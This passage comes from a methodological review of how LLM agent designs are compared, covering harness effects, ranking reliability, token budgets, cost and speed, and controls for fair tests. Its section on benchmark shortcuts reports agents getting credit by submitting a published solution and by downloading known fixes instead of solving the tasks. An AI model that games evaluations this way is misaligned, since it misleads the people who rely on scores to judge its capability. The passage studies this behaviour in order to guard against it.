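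*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how much models and harnesses affect scores across 54 benchmarks. The range of the models' effects was 5.2 times that of the harnesses' effects. But the comparison included very small models as well as the strongest, and a narrower choice of models would have reduced that ratio. On a separate set of 82 hard tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in a simpler harness without image or web tools, a difference of seven tasks.

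Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem if some models suit some harnesses better than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a formula for the best reliability that a ranking of models can reach with unlimited tasks:

highest reliability = A / (A + B/h)

Here A is the variance in the models' general ability, B is the variance from how well each model suits each harness, and h is the number of harnesses tested. If A and B are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one harness but can reach 0.8 with four. In the paper's data, the agreement between model rankings in different harnesses ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. Testing on unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings by at most about 0.10.

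Rankings of complete systems (a model together with its harness) were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. Leaderboards are therefore more trustworthy for a company choosing between two finished products than for a researcher who wants to know which model is better. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested only one version of each design, so even with more questions they could not have told whether loops in general work better or just their loop.

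### Equal limits that favor one design

Lee and colleagues gave every agent a 32,000-token context window, which favored the designs with code, so a larger window might reduce the 30-point gain from code. Testing each design at two or three window sizes would show how much of the gain depends on the limit.

The single-turn agents also didn't get extra attempts to match the loop's additional model calls, so part of the 17-point gain from adding a loop to code execution could come from the extra computation. However, Prokopiou and colleagues controlled for this, and their loop for graph queries still did better.

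### Shortcuts in agent benchmarks

An agent with powerful tools can sometimes score well on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark was meant to test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 logs from 15 agent benchmarks for such shortcuts. A language model judged whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. In one case, an agent asked to design an efficient sorting procedure submitted a published optimal solution and got full marks, with no sign in the log that it had tried to work one out itself.

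About two-thirds of the logs from one science benchmark contained evidence of shortcuts, as did two-thirds of the tasks in another benchmark, AutoLab. Where scores with and without a shortcut could be compared, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 out of a maximum of 1. Those comparisons cover only selected cases, so they don't show that whole benchmark scores are inflated by that much.

Agents with web access can take an especially easy shortcut by looking up the answer. In 71% of attempts in Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the coding problem they were supposed to solve. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked network access. Ma and colleagues also turned it off, because some of the answers to their tasks are online.

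Shortcuts like these can bias a comparison of designs because only some designs can use them. An agent that runs code with internet access could download the answers, while a model that writes a single database query could not. The first design would then look better for a reason unrelated to how it handles data. Lee and colleagues have published their questions and answers, so anyone who tests new agents on them should block web access too.

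Broken tasks can also distort results, especially in sets chosen for difficulty. When Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. One rejected coding task required exact log messages that the instructions never specified. As agents improve, such tasks make up a larger share of their failures. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they account for 20% of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but two-thirds of the failures of one that scores 85%.

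### Similar accuracy at very different speeds

Agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in speed and cost. Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, ran ten models in the same text-to-SQL loop. The agent listed the tables, read the schema, checked its query and ran it once. They used eight BIRD questions on which nearly all the models did well, so the similar accuracy was deliberate. These are five of the models:

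| Model | Accuracy | Average time | Cost per valid query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 6.6 seconds | $0.011 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00 | 8.4 seconds | $0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 12.6 seconds | $0.036 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 54.6 seconds | $0.022 |
| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 79.6 seconds | $0.013 |

Among the four models with perfect accuracy, the slowest took more than nine times as long as the fastest. The two slowest models' times also varied a lot from run to run. The researchers attribute this to unstable online services, so these times may not be typical.

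The last column is the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that are valid. This assumes that the user notices every wrong result and tries again, but an unnoticed mistake could cost far more than another attempt.

GPT-4o's higher cost compared with Gemini 3 Flash must come mostly from the cost of each attempt. Eizaguirre and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4o's lower accuracy, but dividing the cost per attempt by an accuracy of 0.93 adds only about 8%.

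Wrong queries take longer to run as the data grows. One test query took 13 times as long when the researchers increased the data a hundredfold. They therefore stopped each agent after one query so that it couldn't keep running slow ones. A repair loop that takes almost no time on a small database could be too slow on a very large one.

For the same reason, they give partial credit to results with unnecessary columns, since deleting a column is much cheaper than running a huge query again. If a query returns four columns and the question needs three, it gets three-quarters of the credit before adjustments for time and cost.

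The harness also affects cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), the harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. For Liu and Han's models, the most expensive harness cost from less than 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much, depending on the model.

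### Controls for a fair comparison

To find out whether one design is better than another, a team should:

- Use the same version of the same model in every design, with the same reasoning setting.
- Give every design the same data access, including the same filters, schema descriptions and network restrictions. If only one agent can filter records by date, the test partly measures that filter.
- Set the same total token budget, counting every call to the model, and let single-turn agents use what they have left for further attempts. Test more than one context limit.
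- Use the same grader throughout, and have people check some of its verdicts for each design. They should check a sample of the reference answers too.
- Run every design several times on the same questions. Report the spread between runs along with the time and cost per correct answer, and allow for questions that share a template.

The 2025 patient-record comparison met several of these conditions. For each model, the four retriever designs used the same records, context limit and grader. But Lee and colleagues did not equalize the number of model calls, and they published one score per agent without reporting how much scores varied between runs.
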